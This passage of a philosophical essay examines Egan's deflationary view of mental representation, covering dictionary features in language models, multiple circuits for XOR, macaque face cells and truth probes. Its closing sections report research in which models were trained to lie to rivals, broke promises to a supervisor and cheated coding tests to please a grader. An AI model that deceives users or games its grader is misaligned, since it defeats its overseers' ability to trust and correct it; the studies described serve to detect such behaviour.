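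The best evidence that some features don't depend on such choices comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove a theorem about an idealized model whose activity is always a sum of at most *K* features from a fixed list, or dictionary. If the features' directions are distinct enough and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, no other dictionary of the same size can describe the activity exactly with *K* entries at a time, and no dictionary of any size can do it with fewer. A smaller dictionary would sometimes need at least 2*K* entries.

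They explain this informally with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. The person could coin the word "sidewalktree", but would need another word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree standing alone. Separate words, "tree" and "sidewalk", work better once the two sometimes occur apart.

The theorem doesn't prove that real models have such features, but Peng and colleagues predicted from it that many features of small dictionaries would survive in larger ones. In two models that turn text into lists of numbers, about 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries had matches at all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 entries. Some broad features that disappeared at intermediate sizes returned in the largest dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features.

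These results conflict with those of Leask and colleagues less than they seem to. Peng and colleagues counted how many features of a small dictionary survive in larger ones, whereas Leask and colleagues counted how many features of a larger dictionary are missing from a smaller one. Most old features can survive while many new ones appear. The two groups do disagree about whether larger dictionaries bring researchers closer to a single correct list. Good evidence now supports a stable core of features, but there is little reason to treat every entry in a dictionary as one of the model's vehicles.

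The language model's weights are the same in every run, and only the auxiliary network that researchers train to describe it changes. So unstable features count against a claim to have found the vehicles, but not against the existence of activity that passes Burnston's test by having distinct effects on the task.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Egan's theory proper also includes the algorithm. In the lever task, the animal should press for a tone or a flash but not for both, a function logicians call XOR. One algorithm checks that there is at least one stimulus and that there aren't two. Another checks separately for a tone without a flash and for a flash without a tone. It seems a network trained on XOR must use one or the other.

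Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined a network for XOR small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three units each. They first looked for *circuits*, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", consistent with its activity. On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations.

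They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched their steps. A place counted as a match only if changing the activity there had the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. This test is much stricter than correlation, but they still found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Nobody can search a large language model in this way. These results don't tell us how many explanations to expect in one, because it is larger than these networks, which suggests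 more explanations, but it also performs many tasks, which suggests fewer.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a simpler network to explain part of the problem. An input *X* switches on two units, *A* and *B*, and the output comes on if either of them is on. A circuit containing only *A* gives the right answers, and so does one containing only *B*. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help to choose between them, because they are exactly alike. But if an experimenter switches *A* on while *X* is off, the output comes on, which the circuit containing only *B* fails to predict. The corresponding test on *B* rules out the circuit containing only *A*, leaving only the explanation that includes both units.

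In general, testing more kinds of intervention can rule out explanations but can't restore any. In large networks, it is hard to know which interventions to try. The 159 matches had already passed a test of this kind, so further tests may not leave just one explanation.

Méloux and colleagues call the surviving explanations incompatible because they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. These explanations conflict only if the network has a single algorithm in a single place. Someone could say that the network carries out each algorithm under a different grouping of its activity, much as Shagrir's device computes both "or" and "and". Every grouping would then pick out something real, but it would be a mistake to speak of *the* algorithm.

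*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report the whole set of explanations that fit equally well. It accepts that researchers choose what to explain, what kinds of explanation to consider and how to measure error, but treats which explanations then fit best as an objective matter. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly say that evidence establishes what the surviving explanations have in common. They compare the situation to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

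### The parts of the theory proper that stay fixed

The table applies these results to Egan's theory proper.

| Part of the theory | Whether it depends on the investigator |
|---|---|
| How each physical component affects the others, including under intervention | No, apart from labels and scales of measurement |
| Which physical outputs follow from which physical inputs | No |
| Correlations with the normal environment | No, once somebody has specified the environment |
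| The differences in activity to which a later stage responds | No, but they can vary from one later stage to another |
| The axes used to describe the activity | Yes, unless some operation in the system favours certain axes |
| The algorithm | Partly, when several fit equally well |

So Egan's realism holds for the causal organization of a system, but not for every vehicle or algorithm that a theory might posit. Mace and Roskies are right to the extent that some of what she places in the theory proper involves choices that suit the investigator, as researchers who use sparse autoencoders already say about their dictionaries.

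Vehicles are nevertheless more determinate than contents. Further interventions can settle many disputes about vehicles, as they did for the circuit with *A* and *B*. Where no intervention could settle a dispute, as with the rotated axes, the rival descriptions are equivalent with respect to everything the system does or would do, and choosing between them is like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. No intervention on the frog settles whether the content is *fly* or *small dark moving thing* either, but people who prefer different contents still disagree about whether the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet.

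## Whether content explains anything that the mathematics does not

If Egan is right, a complete theory of how monkeys recognise faces needn't specify what any of their neurons represent. Johan Heemskerk replies in *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* that a well-known theory of this kind does specify this, and has to. Heemskerk accepts Egan's two conditions for including content in the theory proper: scientists must use it to classify internal states, and a natural relation must determine it. Heemskerk argues that content meets both conditions in one study of face-selective neurons.

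### Neurons that measure faces

In that study, *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017), Chang and Tsao marked 58 points by hand on each of 200 photographs of faces seen from the front. The positions of the points give a face's *shape*. They then warped each picture to move its points to the average positions. The remaining differences between the pictures, such as skin colour and texture, are differences in *appearance*. A statistical analysis found the 25 main ways the shapes varied and the 25 main ways the appearances varied. Fifty numbers therefore describe any face as a point in a 50-dimensional *face space*, with the average face at zero. Most dimensions affect several parts of the face. The main shape dimension, for example, changes the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes together.

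Chang and Tsao drew 2,000 new faces at random from this space and showed them to two macaques while recording from 205 face-selective cells. Of these, 106 were in a pair of neighbouring regions called ML/MF and 99 were in AM, a later stage of face processing. Each cell's firing rate *r* roughly followed the equation

*r* = **c** · **f** + *c*₀

where **f** lists the face's 50 coordinates, **c** lists the cell's 50 weights and *c*₀ is a constant. The dot means that each coordinate is multiplied by its weight and the results are added. The weights define an axis in face space, and the rate depends only on how far along this axis a face lies.

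An invented cell that responds to only two features illustrates this. Its firing rate is *r* = 20 + 3*e* + 4*h*, where *e* is the spacing of the eyes and *h* is the height of the hairline, each measured from the average. A face with *e* = 1 and *h* = 1 gives a rate of 27. So does a very different face with *e* = 5 and *h* = −2, because the wider-set eyes add 12 to the rate and the lower hairline subtracts 12. In the full space, a face can change in 49 independent directions without affecting the cell's rate.

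A cell dedicated to one individual would instead fire most at that individual's face and less at any face further away, whatever the direction. To test whether cells behaved this way, Chang and Tsao made faces for each of 22 cells, varying them along the cell's axis and at right angles to it. The responses varied only 8.5 per cent as much at right angles as along the axis. Tuning to an axis also explains why some cells that had seemed to pick out a few individuals responded to faces that did not obviously resemble one another.

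The researchers reconstructed a face from the cells' responses to it, using a linear decoder fitted to the responses to the other 1,999 faces. When they compared a reconstruction with 40 candidate faces, the right face was the closest match about 75 per cent of the time, against 2.5 per cent for guessing. They could also predict the cells' responses to new faces. A model based on axes explained 57 per cent of the variation in the responses of 32 cells, compared with 42 per cent for a model based on preferred individuals. Noise in the recordings limited any model to about 72 per cent.

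These units are mixed-selective because an average cell's rate depended on about six of the 50 dimensions. They mix the dimensions almost linearly, which is unusual among the neurons discussed so far. Chang and Tsao suggest that nonlinear mixing is less necessary here because faces already vary in so many ways. Each cell is purely selective for its own axis, but no ordinary word names what the axis measures. If Heemskerk is right about these cells, a mixed-selective unit can have a content that is necessary to the theory of that unit, even though nobody would use it in conversation.

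### The same function with different contents

Most cells in ML/MF had axes that depended mainly on shape, while most in AM had axes that depended mainly on appearance. Chang and Tsao write that the fundamental difference between the regions lies in these axes, "not in the coding scheme". Heemskerk infers that both kinds of cell compute the same function, a dot product, so the function can't be what distinguishes them. Location can't be either, because each region also contained some cells of the other kind. What distinguishes them is that some encode shape and others encode appearance. (Heemskerk's article swaps the two regions in places, but the argument doesn't depend on which is which.)

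An obvious objection is that the cells have different weights. Heemskerk grants that one could treat a dot product with particular weights as a distinct function, but points out that no mathematical principle determines the weights. They reflect how the cell responds to things outside the animal. A list of 50 numbers, with no indication of what each one multiplies, would not explain face recognition.

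On Heemskerk's reading, Egan also requires that a change in content be a change to the system itself. Egan gives no general test for this, so Heemskerk supplies one. A change counts if it affects what the system does with respect to some capacity, such as recognising faces, or how the system does it.

Suppose that all faces became as flat as a mannequin's, but that each face now made a particular sound wherever it had once had a particular shape. Suppose the cells responded to these sounds and later stages could use their responses. If the monkey could no longer recognise faces, the system's function would have changed. If it still could, the system would have to encode and decode the sounds in a new way, so it would perform the same function differently. Heemskerk concludes that replacing the content *shape* with the content *sound* changes the system in either case.

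### Encoding, decoding and three principles

The argument works only for information that the rest of the brain can use. A cell *encodes* a variable if some function turns the variable's values into the cell's responses, and a later stage *decodes* the variable by recovering those values. Researchers can sometimes decode more than the brain can. In one of Heemskerk's examples, a neuron fires at 50 spikes per second for green and 100 for blue, but later neurons respond to every rate above 50 as if it were 50. A researcher recording from the neuron could tell the two colours apart, but because the later neurons respond to both in the same way, the difference isn't part of what the neuron represents.

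For Heemskerk, these limits also provide the natural relation that Egan asks for. The senses and early processing limit what a cell can encode, and later processing limits what can be decoded from it. Neither limit depends on what a scientist wants to communicate. Several descriptions of the content may fit these limits, but Heemskerk thinks content needs to be only as determinate as other things that scientists test.

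Heemskerk offers three principles for finding studies in which content belongs to the theory and not to the gloss:

- The study includes a hypothesis about what the system itself can decode.
- It describes the content in technical terms that are precise enough to test.
- The representation serves a capacity that involves dealing with the outside world, such as recognising a face.

"Shape" is part of Chang and Tsao's theory under the principle about technical terms, because they define it by the marked points and the 25 dimensions. They use "face" in its ordinary sense, so that word is not part of the theory. Heemskerk therefore agrees with Egan that saying these cells represent faces is a gloss.

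This principle would be odd as a condition for having content. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that many cells in V4, an earlier visual area, also respond roughly linearly along an axis from the images that excite them least to those that excite them most. It is not yet known whether a small set of shared dimensions underlies those axes. If nobody ever finds such dimensions, scientists will lack a technical vocabulary for what these cells encode, but that would hardly prevent the cells from encoding it. The principle is more plausible as advice about which studies to examine.

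Chang and Tsao only partly satisfy the principle about decoding. They propose that later brain areas decode the cells linearly, but they demonstrate only that researchers can do so, using cells recorded one after another and pooled across two animals. Pohl and colleagues draw the same distinction by separating a response's sensitivity to a feature from its *functionality*, meaning how the brain uses the response. Heemskerk accepts that the hypothesis needs more testing.

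Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary on *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, doubt that monkeys use these cells to recognise individuals. They cite an experiment in which damage to both superior temporal sulci, where researchers typically find face cells, had only a small effect on monkeys' recognition of individual faces but severely impaired their ability to tell where someone was looking. The evidence isn't conclusive, because monkeys also have a face-selective region further forward. But if later stages mainly use the cells to follow another animal's gaze, Heemskerk would have to revise the claim about what they represent. The evidence about recognition also has a gap. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* notes that researchers had until then tested the axis code only on unfamiliar faces.

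### The deflationary answer

A deflationist can start by arguing that the two kinds of cell compute different functions, just as adding two is a different function from adding three. If *s* is a shape coordinate and *a* an appearance coordinate, a cell that computes 3*s* and a cell that computes 3*a* give different outputs for the same face. "Dot product" names a family of functions, and the weights determine which one a cell computes, so the axis is part of the cell's mathematical content.

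Heemskerk is right that the weights are uninformative until we know what the coordinates measure. If we swapped the labels *s* and *a*, each cell would get the other's description, much as Shagrir's device computes "or" or "and" depending on how we label its voltages. But the deflationist can say what the coordinates measure without saying that anything represents it. The coordinates measure the pictures in front of the monkey, and the cells' firing correlates with those measurements. Such correlations belong to the ecological component of Egan's theory proper.

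The equation for the face cells differs from Egan's simpler examples. The inputs to her adding machine are voltages inside the machine, whereas **f** describes a picture outside the monkey. Chang and Tsao don't know how the brain gets from light on the retina to anything like these coordinates, though they suspect that the process resembles a deep neural network. Their equation summarises the whole route from the picture to the cell, so it describes both a function and a correlation. Heemskerk could fairly say that nobody can yet state this theory without mentioning things outside the animal. But Egan's theory proper has always included such things, and one can mention them without claiming that a cell is about them.

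Heemskerk (2024), in the thesis *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, objects that correlations are too loose for this purpose. Certain complex shapes are correlated with faces, but the cells also respond to those shapes on toast or in clouds, so a theory that mentions only the correlation with faces misses what makes the cells respond. This is a good objection to a theory that consists of one correlation, but Egan's theory proper also includes the causal processes that lead to and follow from the cell's firing. The response to toast and the failure of later neurons to distinguish 50 spikes from 100 are both causal facts. Heemskerk's limits on encoding and decoding therefore improve the theory proper, and a deflationist can adopt both.

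The thought experiment about sounds changes the mechanism along with the supposed content, because a monkey whose face cells respond to sounds must have different connections between its ears and those cells. To find out whether content makes a difference, we have to keep the mechanism the same, as Egan does with Visua.

Suppose there were monkeys whose heads were identical and featureless except for markings, and these markings happened to send the eye exactly the same light as the noses, eyes and hairlines of actual monkeys. Their cells, weights and later stages are the same as those of actual monkeys, and they recognise one another just as well. A scientist there would naturally say that the cells represent markings. If that differs from what the cells represent in actual monkeys, then content can differ without any change in what the system does or how it does it, so content isn't essential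 by Heemskerk's own test.

Heemskerk could answer that the content is the same on both planets, because "shape" in the technical sense means only an arrangement of points, and markings have that too. But then the content can't vary unless the light reaching the eye varies, which makes it hard to distinguish from a description of the mechanism's input. Content isn't essential if it concerns something further out in the world, and the theory proper already includes it if it stays close to the input.

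Even so, being inessential wouldn't by itself exclude content from the theory proper. As Egan notes in *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models*, the ecological component holds only in some environments, so it is part of the theory without being essential to the mechanism. She can exclude content only because purposes help to determine it, so the dispute with Heemskerk depends on whether encoding and decoding determine content without purposes.

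### What remains in dispute

The two sides disagree about whether encoding a variable that later stages decode is enough to make a cell *about* that variable. If it is, the cell's firing can be mistaken even if nobody interprets it. Both sides can accept all of Chang and Tsao's measurements and agree about which later stages use the cells, and both regard "face" as a gloss.

If random noise raises the invented cell's firing rate and the monkey mistakes a stranger for a companion, Heemskerk can say that the cell misrepresented the stranger's features. A deflationist will say that the cell's firing, like that of the frog's cell when an electrode triggers it, had an abnormal cause and counts as a mistake only under a gloss.

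They also disagree about how far the natural limits narrow down the candidates. A photograph taken from very close makes a person's nose look too large. If a cell's firing matches the photograph, it is accurate as a representation of the image's shape but inaccurate as a representation of the head's. Chang and Tsao defined shape by marking photographs, which was a convenient way to measure it, so their definition doesn't show that the cells represent images rather than heads.

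Experiments can help separate properties that tend to occur together. Pohl and colleagues imagine looking for a neural response to the ripeness of apples, using a variety in which the ripe ones tend to be red. The response might depend on colour instead, and researchers could test this with apples that are sometimes ripe when green. They could similarly vary head shape and camera distance independently. Chang and Tsao did something comparable when they showed the monkeys profile views. In 46 AM cells, the weights on the appearance dimensions were much the same for profiles as for frontal views, although the two produce very different patterns on the retina. This counts against the claim that these cells represent a particular retinal pattern.

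As with the unit that responds to "bank", such experiments rule out a candidate content by showing that the response does not correlate with it. Egan's claim is about the candidates that remain.

### A code that changes within a tenth of a second

The cells' axes change during a response. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, showed macaques more than a thousand faces and 1,392 other objects and calculated each cell's axis every few milliseconds. For about the first 100 milliseconds, a face cell used similar axes for faces and objects, pointing in the direction that separates faces from everything else. Then, in less than 20 milliseconds, the axes for faces changed while those for objects stayed the same. In 62 per cent of the cells in ML, the axis for faces reversed along the two main dimensions, and the cells became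 sensitive to finer differences between faces. A decoder trained on the early responses failed completely on the late ones, and vice versa. Chang and Tsao's decoder used responses from 50 to 300 milliseconds, so it presumably blended the two codes.

Rossion and Taubert also asked whether a space built from round fruits would have produced the same neat pattern as the face space. Shi and colleagues' results partly answer this criticism, because axes calculated from objects explained none of the variation in responses to faces.

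Shi and colleagues describe the change as a switch from detecting a face to discriminating between faces. This seems to support Heemskerk, because it explains the reversal by what the animal needs to know, first whether there is a face and then whose it is. On Heemskerk's account, though, the cells have both contents only if later stages decode the two phases differently. A later stage with fixed weights would fail in one phase, as the researchers' decoders did. The deflationist can explain the switch by saying that the function depends on time and the kind of stimulus, with the early axes separating faces from other things and the late ones separating faces from one another.

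The switch might turn "face" into a technical term. Shi and colleagues devised a score for how strongly a single image triggers the switch. Human and monkey faces triggered it reliably, dog faces variably, and objects that merely look like faces weakly. Headless animal bodies didn't trigger it, even though they made the cells fire more than some faces did. The researchers propose the score as a measure of whether the region treats an image as a face. "Face" could then move from the gloss into the theory under Heemskerk's principle about technical terms.

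But suppose that an electrical socket triggers the switch. The cells' response is an error if they represent *face*, but correct if they represent *thing that triggers the switch*. The score shows that the region responds to the socket as it does to a face, but not whether that response is an error. This is the disjunction problem again, in a population that researchers understand far better than the frog's cell.

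### Evidence that would favour one side

Many discoveries would refute a particular claim about content without favouring either Egan or Heemskerk. If later stages turned out to use the face cells only to follow gaze, Heemskerk would assign the cells a different content and Egan would recommend a different gloss. Interventions such as steering experiments in language models provide evidence about use, which both sides need. Shi and colleagues cite an intervention in which stimulating face regions distorted the perception of faces but not of other objects.

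On Heemskerk's account, content derives from encoding and decoding, so two states with the same function, physical realization, correlations and later uses must have the same content. The account therefore rules out the case that would clearly favour it, in which two such states differ in content in a way that predicts behaviour. Content of this kind can't add predictions to a complete theory proper.

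Content could still provide a better way of classifying mechanisms. Some animals might recognise faces with cells that follow axes, and others with cells that prefer particular individuals. These cells compute different functions, but both codes might give later stages the same information about shape. If knowing this let scientists predict which disguises would fool both kinds of animal, classifying the cells by what they encode would reveal something that classifying them by function would miss. That would count against Egan's claim that theories classify states by their functions rather than their contents. She could reply that the two mechanisms share a correlation and a use, which would be enough for the prediction. To answer her, Heemskerk would need to show that predictions get worse unless scientists choose one of the contents that fit that correlation and use.

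The socket example shows what would count as evidence for Egan's view. Someone studying how monkeys find companions would call the response to the socket a mistake, while someone studying how the region detects patterns would call it correct. If the two researchers agree about every cell and every later effect, and predict the monkey's behaviour equally well, then their descriptions differ because their purposes do. If one description led to false predictions, for instance about whether the monkey would learn to ignore the socket, then the monkey's behaviour would be a reason to prefer the other, whatever the researchers' purposes.

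## What survives of claims about a model's beliefs and goals

Many people want to know whether a language model is lying to them or pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend, and some researchers hope to find out by looking inside it. If Egan is right, part of what these researchers report is a finding about the model and part is an explanatory gloss.

### Measurements and labels

The claim that a feature represents deception has a causal part, about what strengthening or suppressing the feature does, and a correlational part, about which texts activate it. The label "deception" attributes a content to the feature.

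Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It is active when the model receives a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or text that mentions the bridge in any of several languages. Other bridges and San Francisco landmarks activate it weakly at most. When researchers amplified it, the model steered every conversation back to the bridge, and even named the bridge when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

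The correlations rule out "bridge" and "famous landmark" as labels. They don't distinguish "the Golden Gate Bridge" from "a mention or picture of the Golden Gate Bridge", because this model receives only mentions and pictures of the bridge. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use the word "feature" for both a vehicle and its content. "The model has a deception feature" can therefore mean that the model represents deception, or only that a direction with certain causes and effects exists, which is all the measurements establish.

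A lot can depend on a feature's label, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a feature is active on 90 per cent of a model's lies to users, 90 per cent of its stories about liars and 1 per cent of its other replies. A bank and a story-writing service both use the model, and each has checked 10,000 replies.

| Service | Kind of reply | Replies | Feature active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Lies to the user | 100 | 90 |
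| Bank | Everything else | 9,900 | 99 |
| Stories | Lies to the user | 100 | 90 |
| Stories | Fiction about lying | 4,900 | 4,410 |
| Stories | Everything else | 5,000 | 50 |

The false-alarm rate is how often the feature is active on replies that do not fit the label. For the label "the model is lying to the user", the rate is 1 per cent at the bank (99 of 9,900) and 45 per cent at the story service (4,460 of 9,900). For the label "lying is involved", it is 1 per cent at both, because the stories about liars now count as correct detections.

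Whether the feature is good enough also depends on what it is used for. At the bank, 90 of the 189 flagged replies are lies, which is good enough if an employee reads every flagged reply but not if the bank blocks them automatically. At the story service, only 2 per cent of flagged replies are lies, so the feature is nearly useless for catching them, but it would still help someone keep stories about lying out of a collection for small children.

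Other researchers can refute the causal and correlational parts of the claim without settling on a label for the feature. If the feature is active on only a tenth of the model's lies in Spanish, the reported correlation doesn't extend to Spanish. If the model lies just as often with the feature suppressed, the feature isn't needed for lying. For a deflationist, a label goes wrong when it leads people to expect correlations that nobody has checked, not when the feature is really about something else. Someone who buys a "lie detector", for example, will expect it not to respond to fiction. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety, and a careless label can easily produce it.

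Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a test that seems to get closer to content. Suppose a model follows a singular subject with a plural verb, and a probe classifies the model's activity as "plural". Researchers then shift the activity until the probe classifies it as "singular", and the model produces a singular verb. They count this as evidence, though not proof, that the model had misrepresented the subject's number. But the test, they add, presupposes a theory of content, since researchers can't tell a misrepresentation from an ordinary link in a causal chain by decoding and intervention alone. A deflationist would say that the standard of correctness comes from English grammar, which people want the model to follow, and that the rest of the test concerns causes and correlations.

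### Belief as a kind of measurement

People attribute beliefs to whole persons and whole models, not to single features, and Egan gives a separate account of these attributions. According to Orlandi, Egan regards common-sense psychology as a social practice that people enforce on one another, and as a shallow theory that leaves open how the brain realizes beliefs. Egan rejects Fodor's view that common-sense psychology presupposes sentence-like structures in the head.

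She compares attributing a belief to measuring a temperature. Someone who says a room is at 20 °C uses a number to pick out a physical state, without supposing that the room has a numerical property. Only some relations between the numbers correspond to relations between temperatures. The steps from 10 to 20 °C and from 20 to 30 °C are equal, and they are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 is twice 10 and 68 isn't twice 50, so the doubling is a product of the Celsius scale rather than a relation between the temperatures.

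On Egan's account, the that-clause in "Ana believes that it is raining" similarly picks out a *causal complex*, whatever in Ana leads her to take an umbrella and tell others to take theirs. It is an empirical question whether anything in this complex corresponds to the clause's subject and verb. *Elaboration and Explication of the Proposed Measurement‐Theoretic Account* (2007), a chapter of *The Measure of Mind*, defends an earlier view of this kind, on which belief attributions are natural-language representations of inner states that have causal effects.

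One of Orlandi's objections to the analogy with scales is that choosing Celsius over Fahrenheit is arbitrary in a way that choosing which belief to attribute isn't, and it is unclear what would correspond to a change of scale. Translating the that-clause into French might count, but the interesting choices are between different contents. Any Celsius reading converts into exactly one Fahrenheit reading, whereas "the dog believes its owner is at the door" and "the dog believes the person who feeds it is at the door" can differ in truth once someone else starts feeding the dog. The analogy is therefore weakest when we have to choose between competing contents.

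Orlandi also notes that an account of belief must distinguish believing that it is raining from hoping that it is. Egan has a fairly easy answer, since belief and hope have different effects. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella, while someone who merely hopes so does not and is disappointed by sunshine.

The most serious objection concerns why the attribution works. "Believes that it is raining" picks out the complex that produces behaviour suited to rain rather than one that produces uncontrollable laughter. Orlandi thinks a realist can explain this by saying that the believer stands in a substantive relation to a representation of the fact that it is raining. Egan, in *precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, rejects any such relation. She could say that rain normally causes the complex and that the complex normally causes people to reach for umbrellas, which is reason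 enough to use the word "rain" to describe it. That explanation works for simple beliefs about the weather, but it is harder to extend to beliefs about Napoleon or prime numbers, and Orlandi is right that the account needs more detail.

The claim that a language model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia picks out whatever leads the model to answer "Canberra", to correct users who say "Sydney" and to send ambassadors to Canberra in fiction. This need not be a single feature, and nothing in the model has to resemble a sentence, so failing to find a Canberra feature wouldn't refute the claim. Finding that the model gives these answers for unrelated reasons in different prompts would be more damaging, because the claim would then have no single set of connected causes to pick out.

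### What truth probes measure

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set a more demanding standard for finding beliefs inside a language model. They propose four conditions for a belief-like internal state, which Millière and Buckner summarize.

| Condition | Requirement | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state tracks whether statements are true | Correlational |
| Coherence | What it indicates about related statements is consistent | Correlational |
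| Uniformity | One decoding method works across different subjects | Correlational |
| Use | The model relies on the state in producing its outputs | Causal |

A deflationist can adopt all four conditions. The test statements already have meanings in English, and researchers know which are true, so they can check whether an internal state meets the conditions without first settling its content. If it does, "belief" would be a good gloss.

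Researchers have mostly looked for such states by training probes to separate true statements from false ones. They often score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0.

These probes have trouble with uniformity. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained on simple affirmative statements, which they classified almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes for layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0. A probe that detected only whether two names belong together, such as "Paris" and "France", would make this mistake, since it would class "Paris is not in France" as true. Probes for the middle layers handled both kinds of statement well.

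In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes for the model Llama 3.3 70B transferred well among five types of truth. But probes trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, failed on those five types, and probes for another kind of lie scored about 0.28 on them. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Truth and sycophancy were more closely aligned in models that had not yet been trained as chatbots. So one direction works for all these cases, but a probe trained on only one kind of lie may not find it.

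Good transfer can also mislead. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies shared a template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognize the template. In that case, the probe would satisfy the uniformity condition without detecting lies in general.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how two labels can fit a probe's training data equally well. In the experiment, a model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1. It should report the bit truthfully to an ally and the opposite to a rival.

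| Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A probe that learns only from conversations with allies gets the same examples whether its makers call it a probe for the truth or for the prescribed answer. With rivals the two are always opposite, so

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu used rewards to train a version of the model Gemma 2 9B until it lied to every rival. At its last layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 for truth when the model was talking to rivals. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals recovered the secret bit from the same activity with a score of 1, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. In a different model, two probes that both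 scored perfectly on conversations with allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

Experiments can decide between these two labels, as they can for the unit that responds to "bank", and the conversations with rivals provide such a test. Other labels then have to be separated. The prompt had stated the secret bit, so the successful probe might have been reading a leftover copy of the prompt. Jayabahu therefore also made a model work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A new probe for the worked-out bit did no better than chance up to layer 16 and scored 1 later on, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay counts against simple copying. But in one test a probe for the stated bit scored only 0.282 when applied to the worked-out bit, so it hadn't found a general direction for truth.

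The evidence that the models use the truth is even weaker. When Jayabahu pushed the rewarded model's activity along the successful probe's direction, at most 2 in 1,000 of the answers examined became truthful. In a model instructed to deceive rivals, the direction from the ally-only probe changed the answers more, although it was the worse guide to the truth. These interventions added the same push in every conversation, so their effects could reflect a bias towards one answer rather than real use of the truth.

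The probe therefore meets the accuracy condition in this game but not the conditions on uniformity and use. The rewarded model must still rely on the secret bit somehow, since it gives every rival the opposite bit. On Egan's account, this dependence is a reason to say that the model knows the bit, even if nobody has found which part of its activity is responsible. Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions apply to a candidate internal state, so the two standards can lead to different conclusions about the same model without contradicting each other.

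### Recording a model's attitudes

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) has proposed a research programme called *propositional interpretability*. Millière and Buckner describe it as a search for "generalized propositional attitudes", which resemble beliefs and desires but lack features specific to human psychology. It is meant to help explain what models do without first settling whether they have minds like ours.

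Suppose the programme produced a running record of a model's attitudes, with entries such as "goal: make the tests pass". A deflationist would read this entry as picking out a causal complex, and would judge the entry by how well it helps people predict and change the model's behaviour. "Goal: satisfy the grader" would be an equally good entry if the tests were the only grader. If a person also graded the code, the two entries would support different predictions, and researchers could test which was better.

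The comparison with temperature suggests a further requirement. Thermometers of different designs agree closely, which is part of the reason people trust them. Methods of measuring a model's confidence don't have this advantage yet. Keeling and Street (2025), whose argument Millière and Buckner summarize, consider the three main methods unreliable:

- Asking the model how confident it is gives answers that vary because text generation is partly random.
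- Checking how often it repeats an answer gives results that depend on settings the user chooses.
- The probability it assigns to a word is not the probability it assigns to a proposition.

A record of attitudes would be more convincing if several methods produced the same one.

### Hidden objectives and reward-seeking

During training, an automatic *grader* scores much of what a model produces. A model that does what its developers intend will behave like one that does whatever the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished these two kinds of model by changing what models had learned about the grader.

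Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty; in the other's, these preferences were reversed. The documents never described how AI models behave, so that the copies couldn't simply imitate a described model. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish only by breaking the promise.

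It was important that the two parties' preferences conflicted. In earlier experiments that changed only one party's preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a coding style, inferred that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style, so it would have seemed to be following the law rather than pleasing the leadership.

The researchers applied the method to early and late stages of a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The percentages show how often each copy broke its promise.

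| Stage of training | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model was also more sensitive on a second task, which gave it an incentive to falsify reports. On 14 coding tests, the influence of the grader's supposed preferences in coding style grew over the run, while the gaps between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed much less. In a separate experiment, training that taught gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points.

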